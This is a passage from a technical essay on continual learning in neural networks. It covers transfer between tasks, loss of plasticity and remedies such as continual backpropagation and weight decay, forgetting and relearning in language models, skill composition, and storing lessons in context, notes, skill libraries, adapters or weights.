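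Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's own method came close to the first pattern in one of their experiments. A network learned to read handwritten digits in twenty versions, each with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed way. The method stores some old examples, and when an update would raise the error on them, it substitutes the nearest update that would not. Scores on earlier versions can therefore improve, and they rose by 2.5 points on average. Forward transfer was only 0.9 points, which is unsurprising, since one scrambling contains no information about the next.

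### Better starts, faster learning and new combinations

A system can build on its past in three ways. The first is to start a new task from a better point. In another of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments, the twenty tasks showed digits rotated by different angles. Before an ordinary network had seen the twentieth angle, it read 64 per cent of those digits correctly, against 9 per cent for an untrained network. Backward transfer was positive at first and later negative. Accuracy on the first angle rose from 28 to 48 per cent over the next three tasks, as the network practised on similar angles, but had fallen to 21 per cent by the end.

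A system can also start a new task no better than a beginner but learn it faster. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato gave each scrambled-digit task its own tiny network, which began as a copy of the previous one. Accuracy after training rose from 18 per cent on the first task to 57 per cent on the last, although each network saw only 1,000 examples of its own task, once each. Yet backward transfer was exactly zero because later training did not change the old networks, and forward transfer was exactly zero because each new network was tested before it received its copy. Testing more often during each task would have shown the gain, because the columns of the matrix would then be learning curves. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives the human example of a mathematician who, after learning hundreds of concepts, picks up the next one faster.

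The third way is to combine old skills into a new one. In the video game Pac-Man, a player must collect pellets while avoiding ghosts. An agent that has learned each skill separately could alternate between them, but it will do better if it finds a route that does both at once. *Learning to Compose Skills* (2017) trained agents to combine skills like this and found that this was faster than learning the whole task from scratch. An accuracy matrix can show such a gain only if one of its columns is a task that needs the combination.

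Models that have learned skills separately often fail to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach language models pairs of mathematical skills, one skill at a time. The models often scored above 69 per cent on each skill, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed both. *Select and Improve* (2026) found something similar with chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts helped substantially if the model had already trained on two-part examples, but gave no improvement if it had trained only on single problems. An earlier study had found that reinforcement learning could teach models to combine skills they already had, so the result may depend on the kind of task.

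Practice at combining skills carries over to new combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined problems in pairs, so that solving the second required the answer to the first, and then tested models on chains of three. Training on pairs rather than single problems raised accuracy on these chains from 40 to 69 per cent for a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58 to 78 per cent for one with 30 billion. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that practising those skills separately may not prepare a model for combined tasks.

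Models find some combinations of skills harder to learn than others. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied models playing Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to solve puzzles with more numbers, and with differently structured solutions, than those they had trained on. They mastered solutions that split the work evenly before long lopsided ones, and remained unreliable on some of the lopsided ones. Models seem to have to learn how to combine skills separately from the skills themselves, at least at this size.

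### When an old habit misleads

Transfer is negative when earlier learning makes a system worse at a new task. A model trained on older text may have learned that "sick" means ill, and so rate "that concert was sick" as a complaint. If there are only two possible ratings, guessing scores 50 per cent, so an old model that scored 20 per cent on sentences like this would have a forward transfer of −30 points.

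A wrong habit of this kind may disappear after a few examples of the new usage. Other harm from earlier training lasts longer, even when the old and new tasks agree. In 2020, Ash and Adams found that a network trained on part of a dataset and then on all of it ended up less accurate than one trained on all of it from the start. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) treats this as an early sign that training can reduce a network's plasticity, its capacity to learn new things.

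### Stability and plasticity

Stability is a network's ability to keep its performance on old tasks while it learns new ones, and plasticity is its ability to learn the new ones. A frozen network is perfectly stable but has no plasticity. A network that trains at a high learning rate on whatever arrives may be very plastic, but it will overwrite much of what it knew. Between these extremes, gaining more of one often means losing some of the other. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that restricting how far a language model's weights could move during fine-tuning protected its old abilities but limited what it could learn.

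How much of an old skill is lost in learning a new one depends on the method. In the two-weight example, replay solved both tasks, while a stronger penalty improved one task but worsened the other. In *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues (2025) expect more progress from systems that keep recombining several specialized models than from changing any single network. Such systems could avoid some of the overwriting, but they would still have to learn which models to combine, which the experiments on mathematical skills suggest can be hard.

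A network can also lose plasticity without becoming more stable. Training still changes its weights but no longer finds good solutions to new tasks.

### How deep networks lose the ability to learn

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) is the main demonstration of this. The researchers turned 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of two-way choices, such as cats against houses, then stop signs against school buses. For each pair, a network went through 1,200 small training images 250 times and was then tested on 200 others. The researchers reset only the final layer's weights before the next pair. They did not retest old pairs, so forgetting could not lower the scores, and the pairs did not get harder over time.

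The network classified up to 88 per cent of the test images correctly on early pairs. At some learning rates its accuracy rose at first because earlier learning helped, but it eventually fell at every rate tested. The 2023 preprint reports a drop from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, which is about how well a linear network does.

A linear network has no hidden layers and can only add up weighted pixels. Its only layer is the final one, which the researchers reset for each pair, so it started afresh every time. Its performance is therefore a baseline for learning with no history and no hidden layers. The deep network had lost nearly all the initial advantage that its extra layers gave it over this baseline.

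In a second experiment, earlier training helped at first but later became a hindrance. Dohare and colleagues trained an 18-layer network to recognize 100 kinds of object, adding five new kinds at a time and keeping all the old images in the training data. At each stage they compared it with a fresh network trained on the same images. The experienced network was more accurate at first. After 40 kinds its accuracy began to slip relative to the fresh network's, and by the end it was 5 per cent lower.

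Many hidden units in the failing networks had gone dormant. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If its input is negative for every example, a small change to its weights has no effect on the network's output, so gradient descent doesn't update those weights and the unit stays off. Other units had become too similar to one another, which also left the network with fewer distinct features to build on. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues argue that the error surface that training descends has already lost most of its useful curvature when the new task begins, and gradient descent becomes ineffective.

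Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, is ordinary training plus an occasional reset of the units that contribute least. It keeps a running score u for each hidden unit:

u ← 0.99 · u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w|

h is the unit's current output, and the sum runs over the absolute values of its outgoing weights. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A unit with an output of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.01 and 0.02 contributes 2 × 0.03 = 0.06. The second unit is more active but has little effect on the rest of the network, so it is the better candidate for a reset.

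A reset gives the unit new random incoming weights, like those it had before training, and sets its outgoing weights to zero so that the change does not disturb the network's outputs. This also gives the unit a score of zero, so the method protects it from another reset for a set number of updates to allow it time to become useful. In the experiment with 100 kinds of object, a layer of 512 units had only about one reset every 200 updates. That was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity there, and the method also did best on the ImageNet pairs.

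### Weight decay, normalization and gradual change

Simpler measures also help, such as weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. In the ImageNet experiment, a standard form of weight decay let the network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks. But in the experiment with 100 kinds of object, the standard system used weight decay and still fell behind.

In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen credits both weight decay and layer normalization with substantially reducing plasticity loss. Layer normalization rescales the signals within each layer to keep them in a steady range, and most language models use it. But Dohare and colleagues found that normalization made plasticity loss worse in their tests, though results may differ between types of normalization.

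Lampinen also mentions the objection that the experiments may exaggerate the effect because they use sharp boundaries between tasks. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) tested this with networks that had to memorize random labels for images of digits, with a new set for each task. When the labels changed all at once, a small network's accuracy fell from 100 per cent to the level of guessing within 50 tasks, even though it used layer normalization. When Liu and Mou blended the old labels into the new ones in steps of 2 per cent, accuracy stayed nearly perfect.

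How much this helps a deployed system depends on what it learns from. The combined requests of a million users probably shift slowly from week to week. An agent that changes employers faces an abrupt change, as does a robot in a new building (Liu and Mou's example). They suggest smoothing such changes by gradually adjusting the mix of old and new data. This is close to replay and has the same drawback of requiring someone to keep the old data.

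Networks can lose plasticity without any abrupt change in their surroundings. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) had found that agents cycling through Atari games lost the ability to learn good strategies, but each switch between games was abrupt. Dohare and colleagues then trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk on a floor whose friction never changed. With a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the robot's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. The robot's own behaviour kept changing during training, which changed the data it learned from. Continual backpropagation with a little weight decay kept it improving throughout 50 million steps of training.

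### Plasticity in language models

All these networks are small by present standards, and the tasks are artificial. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge ran a more realistic test in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026). They trained language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding embeddings, on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, measured how quickly it improved, and then discarded the copy.

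The other languages first made Vietnamese easier to learn and later made it harder. The two smallest models started getting worse at learning it right after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million weights kept improving until the seventh. The decline occurred even though the models had layer normalization and the usual amount of weight decay. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt switches between languages can't be the whole cause. Some units went dormant and some parts of the attention mechanism stopped doing useful work, but no single measurement explained the decline in every model.

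The number of 5-billion-token tasks before the decline began roughly followed

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83

where P is the number of weights. Doubling the size of a model delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8, so larger models last longer but get somewhat less training per weight before it starts. Extended to much larger models, the formula puts the start at about 1.8 trillion tokens for 1 billion weights and about 9 trillion for 7 billion.

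Springer and colleagues took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion weights, from different points in its pretraining and taught each to follow instructions. After this training, the version that had seen 3 trillion tokens performed up to 3 per cent worse than the one that had seen 2.3 trillion, although it had been better beforehand. Models with 7 billion weights showed no such effect up to 3 trillion tokens. Part of the drop was ordinary forgetting, because changes of the same size to the weights did more damage after longer pretraining.

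A model can show a measurable decline and still learn. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, well past the point where, according to the formula, the decline starts for a model of about that size. Yet its close relative Llama 3.1 8B gained 60 points on arithmetic puzzles in the forgetting experiments by Chen and colleagues.

Developers can probably also preserve more plasticity than they do now. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights with different amounts of weight decay and fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. The common setting is 0.1, but settings of 0.3 to 1.0 gave the best results on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. In one model with long pretraining, a setting of 0.3 made the pretraining score worse but the fine-tuned model better, a benefit that a developer who looked only at pretraining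 scores would miss. The experiments involved only one round of fine-tuning, so they don't show how such models would perform after hundreds of rounds.

### What a cure for forgetting would leave undone

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a co-author of the Nature study, thinks the remaining problems are solvable. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview published in 2026, he says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. Sutton and Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning, because they think the world is too complex for any fixed model.

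The published experiments do not show whether continual backpropagation preserves old skills, because they measured new learning. In the experiment with pairs of ImageNet classes, nobody retested the old tasks, and in the experiment with 100 kinds of object, the old images stayed in the training data. Continual backpropagation avoids resetting useful units, but ordinary training can still overwrite them. Sutton may have other methods in mind, and scoring usefulness could also help shield important weights from training, but that would need its own test.

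Lampinen thinks large models are weakest at transfer and cumulative learning, and that forgetting is already much milder in them. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that language models have trained on a huge number of tasks, yet do not always learn an entirely new domain as efficiently or reliably as that experience should allow. Models also have difficulty combining skills they learned separately, which is some evidence for this view, though most of that evidence comes from small and medium-sized models. Lampinen adds that a model can reach new insights in a field such as mathematics even if a mathematician would learn the field more efficiently.

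Sutton and Lampinen could both be right, since preventing forgetting would not by itself produce transfer. Training a fresh network for every task, as in the language quizzes, avoids both forgetting and loss of plasticity, but the tenth language takes as long to learn as the first.

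## Whether building on prior knowledge requires keeping it

A developer who trains a fresh network for every task loses nothing and builds nothing. It is less obvious whether a system could do the reverse, and go on building on earlier learning while losing much of it. The usual argument that it could not runs as follows:

1. New skills use parts of old ones.
2. Ordinary training on one task after another damages those parts.
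3. A system must relearn a damaged part or do without it.
4. So the less a system retains, the less it can accumulate.

Suppose a bookkeeping agent is learning to prepare tax returns. It will need to read invoices, convert currencies and sort expenses, all of which it learned earlier. If its tax training has damaged its ability to convert currencies, it must either repair that skill or produce worse returns. The conclusion could mean that forgetting slows the accumulation of skill or stops it. Which reading is right depends mostly on the third premise, because losing a skill matters little if the agent can relearn it in a few minutes.

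### Old parts in new skills

Experiments with language models support the first premise. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) taught a small Qwen model facts about invented people. Some questions required facts from its training, some required facts from a document in its context, and combined questions required both. For example, a document might name a company's new chief editor, and the model then had to recall the editor's business partner and that partner's occupation. The researchers then used the same reinforcement learning, on 12,800 combined questions, to train models that had learned one or both skills. The model with both skills nearly doubled its scores, even on kinds of question it had not trained on, while the models with only one skill did not generalize well. Once a model had both, as few as 50 combined examples improved it significantly.

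Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, used an even simpler task, with two operations on a five-digit string. One moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451. The other adds 3 to the first digit, so 12345 becomes 42345. Three small models that had learned only the first operation never solved a problem that needed both, before or after reinforcement learning. Training on 100 worked examples of combined problems made no difference. With 300 examples, reinforcement learning raised success on combined problems to between 17 and 40 per cent, but the models had learned the addition only as a step in longer solutions and still scored close to zero when asked to do it alone.

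So a new skill needs its parts, but a system doesn't have to learn each one separately beforehand. Not every new skill uses old ones. The scrambled-digit tasks in the previous section shared almost nothing that could help from the start, so forgetting one would barely have affected learning the next.

### How much damage is avoidable

Plenty of evidence supports the second premise. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning cut general abilities by 33.2 percentage points on average. One model acknowledged that a question was not about food in 99.6 per cent of cases before it was trained on nutrition, but in only 10.7 per cent afterwards. Such losses are worse when a request needs both old and new abilities, because losing either can spoil the answer.

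The damage can also extend to the circuits behind a skill, the groups of components that work together to produce a behaviour. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) measured this in a Qwen model with 3 billion weights learning to answer science questions. Supervised fine-tuning taught the task faster than reinforcement learning but disrupted more of the circuits.

But much of this damage may come from the training settings. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to teach a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to use software tools. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, the model scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on old ones. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on general knowledge, the case in which Chen and colleagues had found that supervised fine-tuning caused the most forgetting.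 With gentler settings, the model matched reinforcement learning on the new task and forgot essentially nothing. When another model learned science and then tool use, gentler settings during the tool-use training preserved its science skills.

The second premise is therefore true of training as people often do it, since developers usually choose settings by the score on the new task, but not of all training on a sequence of tasks. Joshi and colleagues tested sequences of only two tasks, but a deployed system might go through hundreds of updates. Losing 2 per cent of prior knowledge per update would be hard to notice, but only 36 per cent would remain after 50 updates.

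### How hard it is to get a part back

A system may stop showing a skill long before it loses the underlying knowledge. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial language with several interchangeable ways to write each symbol. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only half of these forms. The models soon almost stopped writing the omitted forms. But when those forms appeared in the context, the models could still interpret them and predict what came next. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training. A model trained on two languages and then on only one of them showed a similar pattern.

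Halving the learning rate η doubles the number of steps before a model stops writing the old forms but quadruples the number before its internal representations decay, because the first number is proportional to 1/η and the second to 1/η². If new lessons also take twice as many steps at half the rate, the model can learn twice as many before the old representations decay.

Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, measured how quickly a lost skill can return. Sheikh trained several copies of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked solutions to mathematics problems, after which they solved about 95 per cent of a set of test problems. One copy had seen a few hundred solutions about eight times each, and another had seen thousands once each. After 20 updates on unrelated instructions at a high learning rate, the copy trained on repeated solutions fell to 59.3 per cent, while the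 other lost nothing. Five updates on new worked solutions then closed 98 per cent of the gap. Twenty updates on text that showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics closed it just as well, so that copy had kept its mathematical knowledge.

The original model could already do this mathematics, though. Sheikh also taught it to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7, which it had managed only 0.2 per cent of the time. The copy that saw each solution once reached 66.3 per cent and the copy that saw repeated solutions reached 37.9 per cent, but the same 20 updates wiped out the skill in both. This was only one artificial task, but it is relevant to accumulation because a system that learns on the job has to keep what it learned recently as well as what it knew at release.

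### The arithmetic of prerequisites

A skill with many prerequisites is vulnerable even if each is fairly safe. If it needs k earlier parts and each survives later training with probability p, the probability that all of them survive is

p^k

and the average number lost is

k · (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, this gives the following.

| Parts needed | Chance that all survive | Average number lost |
|---|---|---|
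| 10 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 40 | 0.13 | 2 |

Forgetting looks like a serious barrier in the middle column, since a skill with 20 parts will usually have at least one missing, but much milder in the last column. With ten parts, the system has to relearn only half a part on average. If relearning a part takes a tenth as much work as learning the new skill, forgetting adds 5 per cent to the work.

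The figures in the middle column assume that parts survive or fail independently. In a network, parts share weights, so one update can damage many at once. In the extreme case where ten parts always survive or fail together, the system keeps all ten 95 per cent of the time and loses all ten the other 5 per cent. The average loss is still half a part, because averages add up whether or not the losses are independent. Losses that occur together may also be easy to repair together. In experiments by Palit and colleagues on invented people, one shared shift blocked recall of a whole group of facts, and removing it ended the collapse in recall.

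The objection is weaker if many updates pass before the system needs its old parts. If each part has a 95 per cent chance of surviving one round of training, it has about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten. A skill with ten parts would then lose four on average, and the chance that all ten survive would be about 0.6 per cent.

The parts of a skill can also have parts of their own. Suppose every skill at every level has ten parts and takes one unit of effort to learn once they are in place. If 5% of parts are missing, replacing them adds 0.5 units, replacing what those parts need adds 0.25, and the total stays below 2 however many levels there are. With 20 parts per skill, each level adds a full unit, so the total keeps growing with depth. With 40, each level adds twice as much as the one above it. These sums overestimate the effort because they treat relearning as being as hard as learning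 and ignore parts that several skills share. But they suggest that forgetting adds only modest effort while a skill loses fewer than one part on average, and that it can become a barrier when a skill loses more.

Relearning takes little training only if something in that training shows the system what is missing. In Qu's experiment, some models lacked only one of the two steps, addition, which was an easy one. Without examples of it, they never produced a correct answer to reward, so reinforcement learning could not teach them anything.

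### Agents that forget a skill before they need it

The most direct test of the argument used game-playing and robot agents. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) studied tasks in which an agent must get through an early stage before it can use a skill it already has. While it practises the early stage, it gets no practice at the later one. The study measured only performance on the new task, so forgetting could affect the results only by hindering new learning.

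In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push another object around a wall, in that order. It could already do the last two tasks. With ordinary fine-tuning, it forgot them while learning the first two, and it learned the full sequence no better than a robot trained from scratch. By 100,000 steps, its success rate at pushing the object around the wall had fallen to zero. When it relearned this task, it found a different solution. When its old behaviour was replayed during training, the robot completed all four stages 80 per cent of the time.

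An experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge had a similar result. The agent had learned to play from the seventh room onwards and then had to start from the first. By the time it reached the seventh room, after about 20 million steps, it had lost much of its skill there and never fully recovered it. Replay kept its success rate in that room steady and improved its final performance.

In NetHack, a complicated dungeon game, the agent began as an imperfect copy of a strong program and scored about 5,000 points. It rarely got past the first level, so further training was mostly practice on that level. Ordinary fine-tuning made it worse, and it did not recover. When the researchers penalized it for departing from its original behaviour, it scored over 10,000, twice the previous best for a neural network.

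These agents needed the old skills, lost them through ordinary training, and then relearned them slowly or played worse without them. They were all much smaller than leading language models, and the tasks were chosen so that the agents practiced the old skill only late in training. But work after deployment often involves a similar delay. For example, an agent that spends months designing a project may not need its testing skills until the end.

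### Features that later tasks could have used

Forgetting might also hinder new learning when no task directly requires an old skill. In *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier on 19 tasks in turn, each with five kinds of object, then tested how useful its internal features were for a twentieth, unseen task. For comparison, they saved a copy of the network after every task and let a final classifier use the features of all the copies. Both versions learned in exactly the same way, but the saved copies retained any features that the network later lost.

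After the first task, accuracy on the unseen task improved by a further 27.4 per cent with the saved copies and by only 9.3 per cent with the single network. This almost threefold difference leaves out the first task, from which both versions learned a great deal. Compared with an untrained network, accuracy rose by 36.5 points with the saved copies and 24.9 points with the single network. Because of forgetting, the single network missed about a third of the total gain and about two-thirds of what it could have gained after the first task. The saved copies also supplied more features, but the result held when the researchers compressed them to control for this.

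They then tried several remedies for forgetting.

| Training method | Accuracy just after each task (%) | Gain on the unseen task (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Saved copies of the network | 86.4 | 36.5 |
| Replay of 20 old images per category | 81.5 | 24.7 |
| Protection of important weights | 79.2 | 25.9 |
| Training to keep old outputs stable | 85.2 | 32.1 |
| PackNet, with separate weights for each task | 79.2 | 19.5 |

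Replay and weight protection both reduced forgetting but hardly improved accumulation, perhaps because they also made the network learn less from each task. Keeping old outputs stable worked better, since it preserved more of the old features while interfering little with new learning.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?*, tested whether networks that forget less are better prepared for new tasks, across a range of training methods. Before each new task, they froze the network and trained a temporary classifier on a few examples, usually 5 to 100 per category. Networks that had forgotten less usually did better. Most of the rank correlations were above 0.5. In one set of tasks they reached about 0.9, though in another they were only 0.3 to 0.4.

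Earlier studies had found that methods which reduced forgetting often made transfer worse. These studies measured accuracy after the network had trained on the new task with the method still restricting changes to protect old tasks. Chen and colleagues argue that this accuracy reflects both how useful the old features are and how much the method limits new learning. Their measure separates the two, but the limits on learning still affect people who use a protected system.

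The correlation also doesn't show that less forgetting caused the better transfer. The methods that forgot least could train on all the old data, which may have improved their features in other ways. The saved copies in the experiment by Hess and colleagues are better evidence of cause, because only the forgetting differed in that comparison.

There is less evidence of this kind for language models. Qu and Cheng et al. both compared models that had learned a part with models that never had, rather than with models that had forgotten it. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Lampinen suggests that retention explains much of why larger language models learn more. A rare pattern may appear only a few times in the training data, and a larger model is more likely to retain what it learned from one appearance until the next. If so, accumulation during pretraining also depends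 on retention, across gaps between examples rather than between tasks.

### When forgetting helps

Retention can do harm if the old behaviour is bad. In the robot tasks and Montezuma's Revenge, Wołczyk and colleagues tried the penalty that had worked best in NetHack. It failed completely because it made the agents imitate their old behaviour in early stages they had never learned to handle.

Early learning can also hinder later learning. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues found that agents could overfit to their first experiences and then learn badly from later ones. Periodically resetting the last layers of their networks improved performance. The resets erased what those layers had learned, but the agents kept their stored experience and could quickly relearn from it.

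Deliberate forgetting can help during pretraining too. In *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting* (2023), Chen, Marchisio and colleagues repeatedly reset a language model's token embeddings, the numbers that represent words and word fragments. The rest of the network therefore had to learn features that did not depend on any particular set of embeddings. The model later adapted to new languages faster than one pretrained without resets, and did better when it had little text to learn from.

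A model with little spare capacity has to forget something to learn anything new, as Marek and colleagues found when small models learned Spanish. It is then better for the model to forget details that nobody will need than features that many tasks share.

Some knowledge goes out of date. Suppose a country raises its sales tax from 19 to 21 per cent in January. A bookkeeping agent should stop putting 19 per cent on new invoices, but it will still need the old rate to correct last year's accounts. The agent therefore needs to learn when each rate applies, rather than erase the old one. In the artificial-language experiment by Luo and colleagues, a network stopped producing an old form but could still interpret it, although this was a side effect that eventually wore off.

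### Keeping parts usable

Accumulation requires old parts to remain available to new learning. A mathematician can forget the wording of a proof and still use its method. In some of Chen and colleagues' experiments with pretrained networks, the networks trained with one method forgot more of the recent tasks than those trained with two others, but did better on new tasks. They had kept more of their original, broader training.

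Networks retain some of these general parts without special protection, because later tasks keep using them. Hess and colleagues compared their classifier with a second one that skipped a single task. Just after training on that task, the first classifier was 12 to 23 points better at it, but by the end of the sequence its lead was about 2 points or less. Almost all the skill it still had on the task could also be learned from the other tasks. The parts that most need protection are therefore those that are rarely used but matter when they are, like the robot's last two stages.

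Even perfect retention would not be enough for a system to build on what it has learned. PackNet forgot nothing, yet it gained the least on the unseen task of the methods compared, probably because the features it learned for each task had so little to do with those for the others. Knowledge is of little use in learning a new skill if the system has stored it in a form that works only for the original task.

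A system also has to learn to combine its skills. In Qu's experiment, all three models could perform both operations almost perfectly after training on each, but none solved any of the test problems that combined them. Reinforcement learning left two of the models at zero. The third reached 48 per cent, apparently because it had a few lucky successes to build on. Before reinforcement learning, it could solve 6 of 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 attempts. When the models first trained on 100 worked examples of combined problems, reinforcement learning brought all three to between 31 and 98 per cent.

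Part of the difficulty is passing results from one skill to another. In the chains of different skills studied in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, models had to convert each step's output into the next step's input. They learned these conversions by training on whole chains, but not by practising each skill separately.

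## Context, notes and weights as places to keep what is learned

A system can build on a lesson only if it keeps the lesson where it can use it later. Suppose an online shop's agent reports that a camera sold for $129,900. An analyst explains that the shop's database stores electronics prices in cents and all other prices in dollars, so the camera really sold for $1,299. The system could keep this lesson in the running context, a note, a stored program, an adapter or the model's main weights. The choice affects who benefits from the lesson, what resources it requires and how hard it is to remove.

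### One lesson in five places

The lesson is in the running context as soon as the analyst types it. When the model writes its next database query, it can use the remark about cents through its attention mechanism, which relates each new word to earlier ones. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, explain that full attention scans all the previous tokens for every new one, so the computation per token grows in proportion to the length of the context. If the context fills up and the model summarizes it, the lesson remains only if the summary includes it.

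To keep the lesson for later sessions, the agent can write a note: "Electronics prices are in cents, so divide by 100. Other prices are in dollars." It might do this right after the correction or when it reviews its work at the end of the task. Software can then add the note to every later context, or the agent can search its files for it. Searching works only if something prompts the agent to look, and a price of 129900 may not stand out among thousands of other figures.

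The agent could also write a small program that calculates revenue, dividing electronics prices by 100, then check the program against a few invoices and save it. Later it can run the program without knowing why the division is there.

To put the lesson in an adapter, a developer or an automated process turns it into, say, a few hundred practice questions about prices, and trains the adapter's weights until the model answers correctly without the note. This could happen overnight. From then on, the lesson affects the model's answers whenever the adapter is on, without the model having to look anything up. Training the main weights works the same way, except that every customer's requests pass through them.

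| Place | Capacity and cost | Who else receives the lesson | Reading and undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running context | Up to about a million tokens in some models; longer contexts cost more per token | Nobody outside the session | Readable; disappears when the session ends |
| Note or skill file | Almost unlimited on disk, but takes up context whenever the model reads it | Every agent with access to the file, including later models | People can read, correct or delete it |
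| Stored program | Almost unlimited, and cheap to run | Every agent or person who can run it | Programmers can read it and restore an older version |
| Adapter | Limited by its size; needs training, and separate storage for each customer | Everyone whose requests use the adapter | Not readable as text; switching it off removes everything in it |
| Main weights | Large but finite; needs training and new tests of the whole model | Every user of the model | Not readable as text; going back to an older version also discards everything learned since |

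Sharing a lesson widely can do harm. If a developer trains the cents rule into the main weights, the model may start dividing another company's electronics prices by 100. To avoid this, the model would have to learn whose database the rule applies to, but then it might reveal one customer's details to another.

A stored program can give wrong results if the database changes. If the company converts all its prices to dollars, the program will still divide by 100 and report far too little revenue. An agent that reads the note and does the calculation itself might notice that $12.99 is very cheap for a camera. Someone could correct the note or the program in a minute, but would have to retrain or remove an adapter.

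The original mistake also holds a more general lesson, to check a column's units before adding it up. This one does belong in the main weights, since it helps with any database. *Learning Fast and Slow* (2026), from the project behind the GEPA prompt-writing method, builds this division into training. The details of a task quickly go into the prompt, which leaves the weights free to learn more general ways of reasoning. Combining the two took far fewer training steps than reinforcement learning alone, and the model stayed close to the original.

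### Skill libraries and playbooks

An agent can build up a library of programs. The best-known early example is Voyager, a 2023 agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft. Voyager set itself tasks and wrote a short program for each one. If a program failed, the agent revised it using the error messages and the state of the game. Once the program worked, the agent saved it with a description. On later tasks, it searched these descriptions for relevant programs and added them to its context. New programs could call old ones, so a program for making an iron pickaxe could use earlier programs for mining and smelting iron.

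This is cumulative learning with frozen weights. But Minecraft gives unusually clear feedback, because the pickaxe is either in the player's inventory or not. The shop's revenue program, by contrast, could run without errors and still produce a figure that is wrong by a factor of 100.

The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes skill libraries as part of a wider shift from learning in a model's weights to learning in the software around it. Agents used to have fixed tools and rules of behaviour, but some now write their own tools and revise their own rules.

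Current skill files are looser than Voyager's programs. A skill is usually a folder of instructions in ordinary language, sometimes with programs and reference documents. To save context, the software at first shows the model only each skill's name and a short description, which the model uses to judge whether a task calls for opening the full file. The shop's skill for sales reports might contain the cents rule, the tested program and advice on what to do if a total looks wrong. If the description mentions only monthly reports, the agent may not open the file when a customer asks for a refund on a camera.

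People write many of these files, but agents can also write and edit their own. One method, ACE, maintains a "playbook" of short lessons. It edits the playbook piece by piece because models that repeatedly rewrite a whole document tend to shorten it and lose details. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) describes a version for web tasks. After each series of tasks, a language model reads the record of what happened and marks every existing lesson as helpful, harmful or neutral. The playbook keeps a count of how often each lesson has helped and harmed. After each batch, the model adds new lessons, up to a limit of 50,000 tokens. It can't remove any, so harmful lessons stay in the playbook with their counts.

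### Training a model to do without the text

Notes and playbooks take up context each time the model reads them. Context distillation trains a model to behave as if it had read a text that is no longer there. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees the text c and a question x. Another copy, the student, sees only the question. Training adjusts the student's weights θ to minimize the average over many questions of

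L(θ) = KL(p(·|x,c) ‖ p_θ(·|x))

Here p(·|x,c) is the teacher's distribution over answers, p_θ(·|x) is the student's, and KL is the same measure of difference that Marek and colleagues used to limit forgetting.

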